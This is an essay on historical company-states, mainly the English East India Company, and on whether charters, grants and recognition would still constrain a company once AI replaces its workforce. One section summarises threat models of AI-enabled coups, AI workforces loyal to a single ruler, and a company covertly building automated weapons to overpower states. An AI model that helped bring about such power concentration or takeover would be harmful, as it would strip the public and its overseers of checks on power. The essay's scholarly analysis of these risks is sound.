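# Legitimacy and recognition as limits on company rule, and whether automation would remove them

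## Company-states and the question raised by automation

A company-state was a chartered trading company that also governed. It collected taxes, ran courts, raised armies, signed treaties and fought wars on behalf of shareholders who wanted a dividend. European rulers set up the first ones at the start of the 1600s, and a few still governed parts of Africa in the early 1900s. A company-state needed people to work and fight for it, and it needed permission from several states, beginning with the one that had created it. Advanced AI might one day remove the need for the people, but it is much less clear what would then happen to the need for permission. The record of the company-states is the nearest thing to evidence on how far that need restrained a company.

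### Companies that governed

Each company was created by a charter from its home state, which listed the company's powers. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes charters that granted a monopoly on trade in certain goods across some region of the world, along with the right to found colonies, administer justice, mint coins, collect taxes, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. Home states granted such broad powers because they could not do this work themselves. A voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way, and few treasuries of the time could pay for forts and fleets at that distance year after year. Merchants could pay for them once the law let them pool their money in a permanent body and shut out competitors.

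Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and it gained governing powers gradually. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, dates the right to raise its own forces to 1661, control of Bombay to 1669 and the right to coin money to 1677. The big change came in Bengal, where company troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, the province's ruler, at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the company obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It was now taxing 10 million people, twice the population of England, but by 1770 it was in financial crisis. Parliament rescued it in 1773 in exchange for oversight, which it tightened in 1784. The company gave up trade in 1833 and only governed until 1858, when the British government took over India after a revolt that had started among the company's Indian soldiers.

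The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, followed a similar course and ended sooner. In the 17th century it had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas. By the late 18th century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of that century governing cost more than trade brought in, and by 1800 the company was bankrupt. Its territories became the basis of a colony that the Dutch government ran directly.

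Britain turned to company-states again in Africa, long after their heyday in Asia. The British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, governed much of what is now Zimbabwe and Zambia into the 1920s. *The company-state and sovereignty*, a commentary from the South African history project Whites Writing Whiteness, proposes comparing it with the Dutch East India Company's much earlier rule at the Cape. The comparison is useful because the two companies operated under different assumptions about who may govern.

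The early companies operated under what historians call layered sovereignty, the practice of dividing powers of rule among several bodies without one clear superior. In Calcutta in 1750, for example, the company ran the settlement under an English charter, inside a province that belonged to the nawab, with a trading licence from the Mughal emperor. Who had final authority was unsettled, and for a long time it didn't need to be settled. Political theorists such as Jean Bodin had insisted since 1576 that sovereignty could not be shared, but practice matched this view only around 1800. By the time Britain chartered companies for Africa, European governments took it for granted that governing was the business of states and that a company governed with authority lent by a state.

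### Labour, legitimacy and recognition

Each of these companies faced a labour constraint, meaning that it depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse, desert or revolt. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the East India Company had an army of fifty thousand men. The company's hold on Bengal depended on its soldiers' willingness to serve, and the revolt of 1857 came when many of them refused.

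The companies also needed outside authorisation, meaning everything a company ruler gets from states by permission. This includes the charter, acceptance by other states, use of the home state's courts and markets, and grants from the territorial ruler, the government already holding the land where the company operates. Srivastava notes that in the 1690s the East India Company could not consider freeing itself from one such grant, the Mughal emperor's written authorisation, or *farman*.

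Legitimacy is a belief, held by subjects, staff or the public, that a ruler has the right to rule. Recognition is another state's acceptance that a body may hold territory, make treaties or act as a government. An established government normally has both, which is why people confuse them, but a ruler can have one without the other. A ruler can also be obeyed without either, since soldiers will serve for pay and villagers will hand over taxes for fear of the soldiers.

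In the 1760s the company controlled Bengal without being recognised as its ruler. It had beaten the nawab's army and could have ruled in its own name, but Clive advised the directors to keep a nawab, Mir Jafar, on the throne while the company took all the revenue. He worried that other Europeans might take offence and refuse to accept the company as ruler of Bengal, which would reduce its income. The company therefore paid to keep up the appearance that the nawab ruled.

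The Mughal emperor Shah Alam II was in the opposite position, since almost everybody acknowledged him but almost nobody had to obey him. He issued the grant of 1765, and the company went on governing as his nominal vassal. Yet in 1784 Warren Hastings, the company's governor-general, dismissed the emperor's authority as "a splendid bubble" that the slightest opposition might burst. The company had wanted the grant even though the emperor was powerless, because it had an army but no title.

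### Why a ruler needs other people, and why that might change

The classic account of the labour constraint is *Of the First Principles of Government*, a 1741 essay in which Hume set out to explain how the few manage to govern the many so easily. Because the governed are always stronger, he argued, their governors "have nothing to support them but opinion." He thought this was true of tyrants too. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers who kept him in power, his mamelukes or praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion."

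Hume divides opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that government in general benefits people, and that the present one is about as good as any they could easily get. Opinion of right is the belief that the ruler is entitled to power, or that owners are entitled to their property. Legitimacy, as defined above, is the belief in a right to power, so it is a form of opinion of right.

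Hume argues that a ruler cannot rely on money and fear alone, because both presuppose authority. People expect rewards only from someone already in a position to give them. A tyrant can harm few people by his own strength, so those who fear him are afraid of what others will do on his orders. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has found much the same thing in modern military coups, according to the researcher Tom Davidson in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if no one contradicts them, the announcement comes true. A regime can likewise survive even though most of its soldiers dislike it, as long as each expects the rest to obey.

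The example of the mamelukes narrows Hume's claim a good deal. He grants that a despot can ignore the opinion of the unarmed majority, though not that of "those who have the force in their hands". Their opinion matters only because weapons have always needed people to use them.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research organisation Forethought, that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This reliance spreads power around, whether or not the ruler wants it to. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to a single person. Strikes and civil disobedience would become less effective because the ruler could replace the strikers. The ruler could even discard the allies who had helped seize power. Here, the *automation argument*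 means the general claim that AI able to replace staff and soldiers frees a ruler from needing other people's cooperation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's claim assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They don't expect such systems to be loyal to individual leaders by default, because armies and governments will be under pressure to buy ones that obey the law. But they fear that leaders will push for personal loyalty and that a crisis will let them get it. Most of the routes to power they describe also depend on an existing government. The plotters would presumably inherit that government's standing with other states, whereas a company that set out to rule in its own name would have no such standing to inherit.

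Hadshar has also made the argument for a wider public with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that anyone attempting something on this scale has had to convince a large workforce that the project is good, or at least acceptable, and that with an AI workforce they would no longer need to.

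Automation therefore bears on legitimacy as well as on labour. Staff who stop believing in a ruler's right to rule hurt the ruler only if they refuse to do their jobs, as when clerks stop filing or soldiers stop shooting. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that leaders who need many helpers have to come up with ideologies and justifications that those helpers can rally behind, and that this limits what the leaders can do. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread so widely that the country could not function. With enough automation, the country would function even if discontent were just as widespread.

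Developers can build some of the refusal into the machines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Under a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If training produces that disposition, an automated workforce would keep some of the old check. But the company writes the document and trains the model, and it can revise both, which no sultan could do with his mamelukes.

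Legitimacy with the wider public limits a company partly through labour, since subjects who reject a ruler may stop working or paying taxes, and automation weakens that limit too. But it also works through customers, voters, juries and legislators, whom the company does not employ. Davidson thinks even a president with a robot army would avoid using more force than necessary, because it is useful for people to keep seeing one's leadership as legitimate. Recognition depends even less on labour. A foreign government can withhold it by turning away a ship or declining to honour a treaty, and a home court can refuse to enforce a contract. Others would still make these decisions even if a company automated every job it has.

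### The argument in four premises

That last observation suggests a reply to the automation argument, at least as it applies to companies. The reply has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Company rule needed both labour and outside authorisation.
2. The need for outside authorisation limited companies as tightly as the need for labour did.
3. Automation replaces only the labour.
4. So states would still constrain an automated company.

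How reassuring the fourth premise is depends on the second. If the need for outside authorisation was real but weak, a fully automated company would still depend on states, though perhaps only slightly. All four premises are open to dispute.

Statements by the East India Company's own leaders count against the first claim. Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 and found that, after the conquest of Bengal, the directors went from treating their sovereignty as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament to claiming it as their own right. This contributed to their disputes with Parliament over the charter. When Clive told the House of Commons in 1769 that the company was sovereign in Bengal, he named no grant as the source. This is good evidence of what the company's leaders believed, or found it useful to assert, but weaker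 evidence that they could do without permission. In the same years they were collecting taxes under a Mughal grant and were about to ask Parliament for money.

I expect historians would resist the second premise most, but few have framed the question this way.

Phillips and Sharman explain the decline of the company-states without much reference to permission. As the companies' territories grew, the cost of governing and defending them used up their profits, while the home states became able to project force across oceans themselves. In their account, the Dutch company failed because it ran out of money. But the companies' survival, in the same account, also depended on the weakness of the states that chartered them, and a state strong enough to replace a company is also strong enough to attach conditions to its charter. The directors in London thought little of permission on its own. Without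 territorial revenue, they wrote in 1689, a royal charter left them "fit onely to trade where no body of power thinks it their interest" to stop them.

The third premise has the most opponents among people who write about AI. They mostly accept that robots cannot issue a charter, but argue that a company with enough force may not need one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated army from scratch, and Forethought describes a small group developing weapons in secret, with no human workers to blow the whistle. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how this could happen. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast gap in capability, and a company that kept its best systems to itself might develop weapons that threatened the US military. 80,000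 Hours adds that a few actors could become rich enough to bypass existing institutions.

A less obvious difficulty with the third premise comes from Hume. A charter may have been valuable partly because of its effect on the company's own people. An officer who would serve a company under the king's charter might not serve a band of outlaws, and a sailor might desert a ship that his own government called a pirate. To the extent that permission helped a company secure labour, a company without human staff would lose that reason for wanting it, but it would still value permission that gave it access to ports or courts.

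*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the most sweeping argument against the fourth premise. It argues that the power of autonomous AI is neither derived from nor authorised by law or the state, and could bypass the state almost entirely. This does not seem enough to show that companies could bypass the state, because the East India Company's cannon did not get their power from law either, and the company still needed a charter.

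Others doubt that states would stand by. A reader replying to Cotra thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the East India Company, told readers in August 2026 that the instruments for dismantling entrenched corporate power "still exist" but that governments lack the nerve to use them, Common Dreams reported. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, question whether the relationship is a contest at all, because states and AI companies can add to each other's power as well as erode it. The East India Company and the British state strengthened and weakened each other for more than two centuries.

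Whether automation would remove these limits depends largely on how much company rule relied on permission, separately from labour and money. The companies' overall rise and fall cannot show this, because labour, money and permission usually failed together. Cases in which a state withdrew some permission but the company kept its soldiers are more revealing.

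## The charter and the home state that granted it

A company-state needed a charter before any other permission, because the charter created the company. In seventeenth-century England, a group of merchants could own property, sue and continue after its founders died only if the Crown or Parliament had incorporated it. The home state could later shorten the grant, sell it to someone else or revoke it, and it did all three to the East India Company between 1693 and 1858. The Company kept its ships, forts and soldiers for most of that time, so its disputes with Crown and Parliament are a reasonable test of how much the charter mattered on its own.

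### What the charters gave

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I made the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and burgesses "one body corporate and politick," in the words of the *Charter of the East India Company*. In *The Semi-Sovereign Corporation*, Greenwood (2005) argues that judges looked for such phrases when deciding whether a corporation existed. "Politick" also had a literal meaning, because a corporation made laws for its own members, as a university or the City of London did.

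The grant gave the company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. Anyone else who traded there without its licence could lose ship and cargo. Ilbert (1922), in *The Government of India*, sets out the limits on the grant. The company could fine or imprison people under its by-laws, but the by-laws had to be reasonable and consistent with English law. It could not trade in places belonging to a friendly Christian ruler who did not want it there. The queen could end the grant on two years' notice if the trade did not seem profitable to the realm. James I made the charter perpetual in 1609, but he could still end it on three years' notice and proof of injury to the nation.

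Elizabeth's charter did not explicitly give the company the power to wage war or conduct diplomacy, which put the company at a disadvantage to the Dutch company founded two years later. Charles II granted these powers in stages.

| Charter | What the Crown granted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1661 | Command of the company's forts; warships, men and ammunition to defend them; power to make war and peace; courts for civil and criminal cases | War and peace with non-Christians only; judgments according to English law |
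| 1669 | Bombay, with "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" | The company held the island from the Crown for a rent of £10 a year |
| 1677 | A mint at Bombay | The coins were good in the East Indies but not in England |
| 1683 | Power to raise troops, declare war on "heathen nations" and use martial law | The Crown kept sovereignty over every fort and could step in on war and peace |

Charles gave the company absolute sovereignty over Bombay, but as a tenant, on the kind of tenure someone might have for a field held from the royal manor of Greenwich. This looks contradictory to a modern reader, but under layered sovereignty nobody had to resolve it. The directors explained in 1669 that they acted by the king's authority and that their subordinates acted by the directors' authority.

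In 1687 James II let the company issue a charter under its own seal, creating a town corporation at Madras with a mayor and aldermen. The company's governor had asked for this because he wanted nobody in India to hold a commission directly from the king. He said such men would have "the wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" and the company would eventually have to remove them.

### East India Company v. Sandys

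All these grants came from the king alone, and many English merchants doubted that a king had the power to make them. The company's suit against Thomas Sandys, one of the "interlopers" who traded to Asia without a licence, became the test case. The company had the Admiralty stop Sandys's ship on the Thames and sued him in the Court of King's Bench. Pettigrew and Van Cleve point out in *Parting Companies* that it deliberately asked only for damages, which spared the court from ruling on the company's much more doubtful power to confiscate interlopers' ships.

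According to *The Argument of a Learned Counsel, upon an Action of the Case*, published in London in 1696, one of Sandys's lawyers conceded that the king could forbid a particular subject to leave the country and, in war or plague, could forbid everyone to visit a particular city. But the lawyer argued that the king could not use that power to grant one body a permanent monopoly of a trade, because trade was free at common law and Parliament had protected it in a series of statutes going back to Magna Carta. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 had declared royal grants of "sole buying or selling" void.

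That statute exempted companies of merchants that existed to keep a trade in order, and this exemption was the company's obvious defense. The lawyer replied that the East India Company did not do business like the companies Parliament meant to exempt. Any merchant could join the Turkey Company for a small fee, and its members then traded with their own money under common rules. The East India Company did all the buying and selling itself, and its members owned only shares. The lawyer called it a single invisible merchant and said that dealing with it was "a kind of dealing with Spirits."

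The company relied on the king's control of foreign affairs. Its customers in Asia were infidels, and old authorities held that no subject could trade with infidels without a royal licence, in case he lost his faith. Sandys's lawyer answered that such a licence implied confidence in the holder's religion, which no king could have in a corporation whose shareholders changed every day. The company also argued that it, not the Crown, had built the forts, paid the soldiers and conducted the diplomacy that made English trade in the East Indies possible. The defence replied that this made the company "a sort of republic for the management of trade," which altered the constitution of England.

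Chief Justice Jeffreys ruled for the company despite Magna Carta's promise of safe conduct to merchants. In a passage that the case summary *The East India Company v Sandys* reproduces, he reasoned that kings gave foreign merchants safe-conducts because they had an absolute power to keep them out. The king had "the sole power of this trade, as of war and peace," so he could give it to whomever he liked.

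The company thus won its monopoly through a ruling that the king had the right to grant it. Jeffreys left the company one possible basis for a right of its own, a remark borrowed from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius that nearly a century's possession of the trade would "in time give a right." But he also said it would be hard to defend all the charter's powers of forfeiture and imprisonment.

After the Revolution of 1688 drove out James II, the courts became less accommodating. Sir John Holt, who had argued for the company in the Sandys case, became chief justice and soon ruled that the common law courts could review a seizure that a company court had approved. Defending such a seizure would have exposed the company's charter to the court's scrutiny, so the company settled the claim. Holt later held that even a seizure ordered by the king was illegal. The Royal African Company, which held a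 similar charter for the slave trade, told its agents in Jamaica that it would rather lose its share of a seized cargo than have its powers "tryed at this time."

The East India Company's lawyers were just as cautious in Parliament. In *An Apology for the East-India Company* (1690), the barrister W. A. recalls preparing a speech to justify the company's actions to a Commons committee, but more senior lawyers preferred to argue that nobody had proved the allegations. Evidently neither company was confident that its charter would withstand close scrutiny.

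### When Parliament gave the monopoly to someone else

In the 1690s the East India Company lost most of its legal protection while keeping everything it owned in Asia. A group of rival merchants had petitioned for its trade, and the House of Commons asked William III to give the company its three years' notice. After two years of argument, the company forfeited its charter in 1693 because it had forgotten to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company, got the charter back with what Ilbert calls "profuse bribes," on condition that the company accept further regulation.

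Child's company promptly used its renewed powers to hold another ship, the *Redbridge*, in the Thames. In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament forbade it. The directors told their agents in Asia to ignore the resolution and show interlopers no mercy, and in practice the trade stayed closed.

In 1698 Parliament went further and offered the trade to whoever would subscribe to a £2 million loan at 8 per cent. The government needed that sum, and the company had offered only £700,000 for a monopoly secured by law. Most of the subscribers formed a new company, and the old one was to lose its trading rights in 1701.

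The new company had legal backing but lacked the old one's ships, forts and contacts. The old company subscribed £315,000 of the loan, which gave it a large stake in its rival, and then obtained an Act that let it continue as a trading corporation. The two agreed to merge in 1702, and the old company surrendered its charters in 1709 to complete the merger. Ilbert judged that the new company's privileges had been of "no real value" to it.

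So a charter was of little use without forts and ships. But the old company, which had both, never tried to manage without a charter. It bribed officials for one in 1693, bought into its rival's in 1698 and finally dissolved itself to share in a grant that Parliament had authorised. Its agents could ignore the House of Commons in Surat or Madras, but the company could not, because it sold its goods in London.

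The Royal African Company faced many of the same accusations as the East India Company, in the same courts, but fared much worse. Parliament largely opened the slave trade to its competitors, and the company collapsed financially. Pettigrew and Van Cleve attribute the difference partly to the two companies' opponents at home and partly to what each company could do for the state. The East India Company had the beginnings of a territorial government that could project English power in Asia, and it supplied the military at home. The African Company could offer neither. If they are right, the home state's leniency depended partly on how much it needed the company.

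After the merger, the company bought its charter renewals. In 1707 it made an interest-free loan of £1.2 million in return for an extension. In 1730 it provided another £200,000 interest-free and accepted a cut in the interest on the older debt from 5 to 4 per cent, and in 1744 it lent more than a million pounds at 3 per cent. Parliament had little reason to revoke a charter that brought in money on these terms, but the company could never treat renewal as a formality.

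### How the directors described their own authority

Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* uses the company's own minutes to trace how its view of itself changed. The study covers many meetings because the directors met three times a week and the shareholders every quarter. Searching for the word "sovereignty" would have missed most of the relevant material, since the term was not yet well established, so Srivastava looked for claims about the company's "rights." For the years 1750 to 1775, Srivastava also counted how often the company's sovereignty came up as an item of business.

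The count rises around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies and again after 1765, when the company began to collect Bengal's taxes. It is highest in 1773, when Parliament was legislating on the company. Srivastava argues that wars end in negotiations, where the company had to state what it was entitled to, and that after repeating these claims often enough it came to believe the entitlement was its own. The wording shifted in the same direction. When the directors petitioned against the rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances." By the 1770s they spoke only of rights.

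This is weaker evidence about sovereignty than Srivastava thinks. A landowner would also have talked of rights if Parliament had threatened to take over his estate, and the company's talk of rights peaked in 1773, when it faced a similar threat. The directors appealed to English law and the nation's good faith, as an English subject would when pleading with Parliament and a foreign prince probably would not have. The grander view of the company's position also predates its rule in Bengal. Within a few years of the Sandys ruling, its directors already held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament ended at England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed.

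Still, the company's relationship with the Crown had changed by 1769. The Crown wanted the commander of a royal ship to have a vote on the company's governing councils in India, and the discussion was about "the powers it may be proper for the company to give the crown." The directors refused the vote but let the officer join their deliberations on war and peace, only where the king's forces were involved.

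### Parliament rewrites the terms

The quarrel over Bengal started over money in 1767, when the directors separated the company's trading profits from its new tax revenues and claimed that the public had no right to a share of the taxes. Lord Chatham, the former William Pitt, who had led Britain through the Seven Years' War, replied that the territory belonged to the Crown. Srivastava reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the company "deliberately ambiguous" about who was sovereign. The inquiry ended in a deal under which the company paid Parliament £400,000 a year in place of any claim on the revenue. The deal left ownership unsettled, and two years later Clive told the Commons that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together.

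The company soon ran out of cash and needed a rescue. Lord North, the prime minister, offered £1.5 million in exchange for a governor-general in India and closer supervision. The Commons had already voted by a wide margin that all territory acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown. In 1773 Parliament resolved that the company's "military and civil powers" belonged "of right" to the state. The directors replied that they would rather do without the money. They fought hardest over appointments, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months, and whoever held office there could start and finish a war in that time.

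The Regulating Act of 1773 gave each side part of what it wanted. Parliament created the post of governor-general and a supreme court at Calcutta. In 1687 the company's governor had feared that royal appointees would be independent of the company. The new court's judges were, and they soon came into conflict with Warren Hastings, the first governor-general. But Hastings already worked for the company in Bengal, and the company went on appointing presidents and councils for its main settlements. North also dropped the argument about who owned Bengal, and he left the monopoly alone because he had realised that it was the main way Indian revenue reached Britain.

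In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss Hastings, their governor-general, for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that it would be wrong to remove him in the middle of a war, so he stayed in office a little longer. Parliament took up the company's affairs again and passed Pitt's India Act in 1784. Under the Act, the directors shared the government of India with six commissioners, known as the Board of Control, who had the final say. The Act also prohibited "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion."

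The company learned to use the new arrangement to its advantage. When the Nabob of Arcot, an Indian ruler, sued it in 1791 for an account of revenues it had collected from his lands, its lawyers argued that no English court could hear the case because the company was a sovereign power, or at least the delegate of one. They added that it could not comply anyway, since it was "under the absolute authority of the Board of Controul." Greenwood finds the argument ambivalent, but the ambivalence was useful to the company, which could claim to be beyond the court's reach as a sovereign and blameless as a subordinate.

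### The trial of Warren Hastings

The fullest argument over where the company's authority came from took place at the impeachment of Hastings, which opened in the House of Lords in February 1788 and lasted seven years. Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who led the prosecution, had defended the company's chartered privileges in the 1760s. He now described it as "a subordinate sovereign power," sovereign over the people it governed but subordinate to the state that had entrusted it with power. Burke could therefore accept everything Clive had said about the company's power and still hold that it had to answer for how it used that power.

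Hastings had claimed that a neighbouring ruler ceded sovereignty over Benares to the company, that no Act of Parliament mentioned it, and that its rights rested on "the law, custom, and usage of the Mogul empire." If that was correct, a company could hold power from a source outside its home state, and Parliament could not withdraw that power because it had never granted it. Burke replied that no government had ever meant to delegate absolute power, and that the Mughal emperor had not done so either, because the same law of nations applied in Asia as in Europe.

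The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, as Burke had expected given the company's connections in Parliament. The trial had lasted seven years and begun three years after Hastings sailed home, so it was in any case a poor way to restrain a governor. But Parliament adopted Burke's view of the company in the Charter Act of 1813, which renewed the company's government of India for twenty years and described the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories as undoubted. The Act also opened the Indian trade to other British merchants and left the company with a monopoly only on trade with China.

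### How far the charter bound the company

After 1813 each renewal left the company with fewer powers. Parliament ended its trading altogether in 1833, and in 1853 took away the directors' power to fill posts in India, which they had fought hardest to keep eighty years before. In 1858 Parliament took over the government of India. The company had a larger army than Britain's by 1800 but never used it against Parliament to save its charter, which is the best evidence that the charter bound it.

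Geography is part of the explanation, though. The directors and most shareholders lived in England, where Parliament could have seized their property or imprisoned them. A board in Calcutta might have been less obedient under the same charter. It is hard to tell how much of Parliament's power over the company came from the charter and how much from the owners living in England, because in the English case the two always went together.

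The company could also influence the body that set its terms. It had bought its charter back in 1693, and in 1773 its friends in Parliament helped it keep much of what North had tried to take. It could also present the charter as property. In 1783 the directors complained that a bill to reform the company amounted to "seizing their property," an argument with some force in a Parliament of property owners. Parliament eventually imposed direct rule, but only eighty-five years after the Regulating Act. For much of that time the company made the day-to-day decisions in India, and the charter constrained it only loosely in any given year.

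### From charters to registration

While incorporation required a special grant, the state could decide case by case whether a company deserved to exist. Stewart Kyd's treatise of 1793 defined a corporation as a "political person" created to serve some object of public policy. Corporations were few, and Greenwood notes that the United States still had only eight in manufacturing in 1801. During the nineteenth century, general incorporation laws ended this system by letting anyone who filed the right papers form a corporation. Britain introduced incorporation by registration in 1844, and American states passed similar laws. The Levant Company, also known as the Turkey Company, illustrates the change. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1581, and it dissolved in 1825. When businessmen founded a new Levant Company in 1918, they registered it under the Companies Acts like any other firm.

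The old charters had combined legal existence with monopoly and the powers of government. Registration made legal existence available to everyone, but without the monopoly or the governing powers. The state also lost a source of leverage. Parliament had extracted loans and reforms from the East India Company because the company's privileges kept expiring, whereas an ordinary registered company has no renewal date at which a government can demand new terms.

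A corporation still exists only because a statute allows it to, and its shareholders are protected from its debts only because courts enforce limited liability. Legislatures can change the terms for all companies at once. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because a charter was a contract. States responded by reserving a right to amend the charters they granted later.

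*The Enduring Charter* (2024) argues that the formal separation of companies from governments hid their deep interdependence, and that this helped private firms thrive in the colonisation of Africa. International law then protected such firms as holders of rights while sparing them many of the responsibilities. Companies that wanted to govern territory themselves needed more than registration. The founders of the British South Africa Company could have registered a mining company in 1889 without anyone's permission, but they sought a charter from the Crown because they wanted to rule.

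## Grants and treaties from the rulers of the territory

A charter from London or Amsterdam gave a company rights against its own countrymen, but none against the rulers of the places where it meant to trade. The company also needed those rulers' permission, and needed it badly for most of the seventeenth century, because Asian rulers could expel European traders. It is harder to see why companies kept seeking grants from rulers they had already beaten in battle, and why they paid so much for them.

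### The Mughal grants

The English company once tried to do without Mughal goodwill. In 1686, under Sir Josiah Child, it went to war with the emperor Aurangzeb over customs duties and its position in Bengal. Mughal forces drove it out of Bengal, arrested its staff at Surat and besieged Bombay. In 1690 its envoys prostrated themselves before the emperor, who let the company resume trading in return for a fine of 150,000 rupees and a promise of good conduct. Aurangzeb's permission was valuable to the company because he could withdraw it and stop the trade.

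The directors also found Mughal grants useful against their own government. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* quotes their instruction that agents should obtain grants "in the name of the English East India Company only" and not for the English nation. The king could not easily claim to have lent the company a right that it had received from the emperor.

The most valuable early grant came in 1717, after an embassy had spent two years at the court of the emperor Farrukhsiyar. The company could now trade in Bengal free of customs duty for 3,000 rupees a year, and within a decade Bengal supplied 70 per cent of its trade. The emperor also allowed the company to acquire 38 villages around Calcutta, but the governor of Bengal, who by then obeyed Delhi only when it suited him, refused to hand them over, and the company could not force him to. The company's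 employees used the customs passes to carry their private goods duty-free. Successive governors insisted that the emperor had never intended this, and Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab whom Clive defeated at Plassey, gave the abuse as one of his reasons for attacking Calcutta in 1756.

By 1765 the company was strong enough to rule Bengal without asking permission. Its army had won at Plassey and then, in 1764, at Buxar, where the emperor Shah Alam II was on the losing side. Clive wrote that the company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name." Yet in August 1765 he had the emperor grant the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Mughal practice divided a province between a *diwan*, who collected taxes and heard civil suits, and a nawab, who commanded the troops and punished crime. The company became *diwan* and left a nawab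 in place. It promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year and the nawab about 5.4 million.

English law largely explains why the company wanted to hold Bengal by grant. In 1757 the Crown's law officers, Charles Pratt and Charles Yorke, had advised that anything the company conquered belonged to the Crown. Land it obtained by treaty or grant from an Indian ruler belonged to the company, although the king remained sovereign over the English who lived there. This advice gave the company a strong reason to say that it had been given Bengal, even though it had conquered the province. When Parliament began to claim Bengal two years after the grant, the directors could reply that their revenue came from the Mughal emperor.

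Other Europeans were a second reason to keep a nawab. The French and Dutch companies traded in Bengal under their own Mughal grants, and they could accept orders from a nawab that they would have resented from an English competitor. In 1759, when Dutch ships brought troops up the river towards Calcutta, Clive's men fought them in the nawab's name, because Britain and the Netherlands were at peace. Clive was also thinking of these rivals when he advised keeping Mir Jafar as nominal ruler. The Dutch preferred Mir Jafar too, and in 1763 the two companies agreed that he should return to the throne while the English kept control. He died early in 1765, and the English company installed his son.

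The grant also gave the company the use of existing officials, which it needed because few of its own employees could read Persian revenue accounts or knew what a village owed. Under the diwani these officials kept their posts, supervised by an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, and landholders went on paying much as before. The company took over the collection itself only in 1772. This benefit concerns the labour constraint, and a ruler with automated clerks and tax collectors would have less use for it. Automation would not have affected the advice of Pratt and Yorke, or the Dutch.

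William Bolts, a merchant who had fallen out with the company, complained in 1772 that it had placed itself between the real sovereign of England and "two mock Sovereigns" in India, the nawab and the emperor. The company paid both men large sums at first but soon reduced them. By 1772 it had cut the nawab's allowance to 1.6 million rupees. At about the same time Warren Hastings stopped the emperor's tribute, on the ground that Shah Alam had moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, the company's rivals. Hastings then sold two districts set aside for the emperor to the ruler of Awadh for 5 million rupees. Burke later included this among his charges against Hastings. The emperor had no court or army through which to enforce the tribute, so the company kept the diwani without paying for it.

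The company also kept striking rupees in Shah Alam's name until 1835, twenty-nine years after his death. In Mughal India, putting a ruler's name on coins acknowledged him as sovereign, so historians often cite these rupees as proof of how long the fiction of Mughal sovereignty lasted. The company had a more practical motive too. Bengal's moneychangers discounted rupees from earlier years of a reign, so the company stamped every coin with the nineteenth year of Shah Alam's reign, whatever the actual date. People trusted these coins, and by 1835 the company was keeping his name on them more to suit users' habits than to protect an emperor's rights.

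### A promise to the ruler and a title against rivals

The English and French companies had each backed claimants to thrones in southern India and taken grants from the princes they supported, so their dispute over territory was also a dispute over which princes were the lawful rulers. Britain and France settled it in Article XI of the 1763 Treaty of Paris, which ended the Seven Years' War between them. They agreed to acknowledge Muhammad Ali as lawful nawab of the Carnatic and Salabat Jang as lawful ruler of the Deccan, without consulting either man. Salabat Jang's brother had deposed him seven months before the treaty and later had him killed.

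The article made good sense as an agreement between Britain and France about whose grants and treaties they would accept as valid. Muhammad Ali was the British candidate, so France could no longer object that his grants to the English company came from a usurper. The article was worthless, however, as a decision about who ruled the Deccan.

Muhammad Ali, the Nabob of Arcot, gained much less than the company did from his status as a sovereign. That status made his signature valuable to the company in 1763, but it left him without a remedy when he sued in 1791. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 1793 because it regarded his agreements with the company as treaties between two sovereigns, which an English judge could not enforce. In 1801 the company took over the government of the Carnatic altogether.

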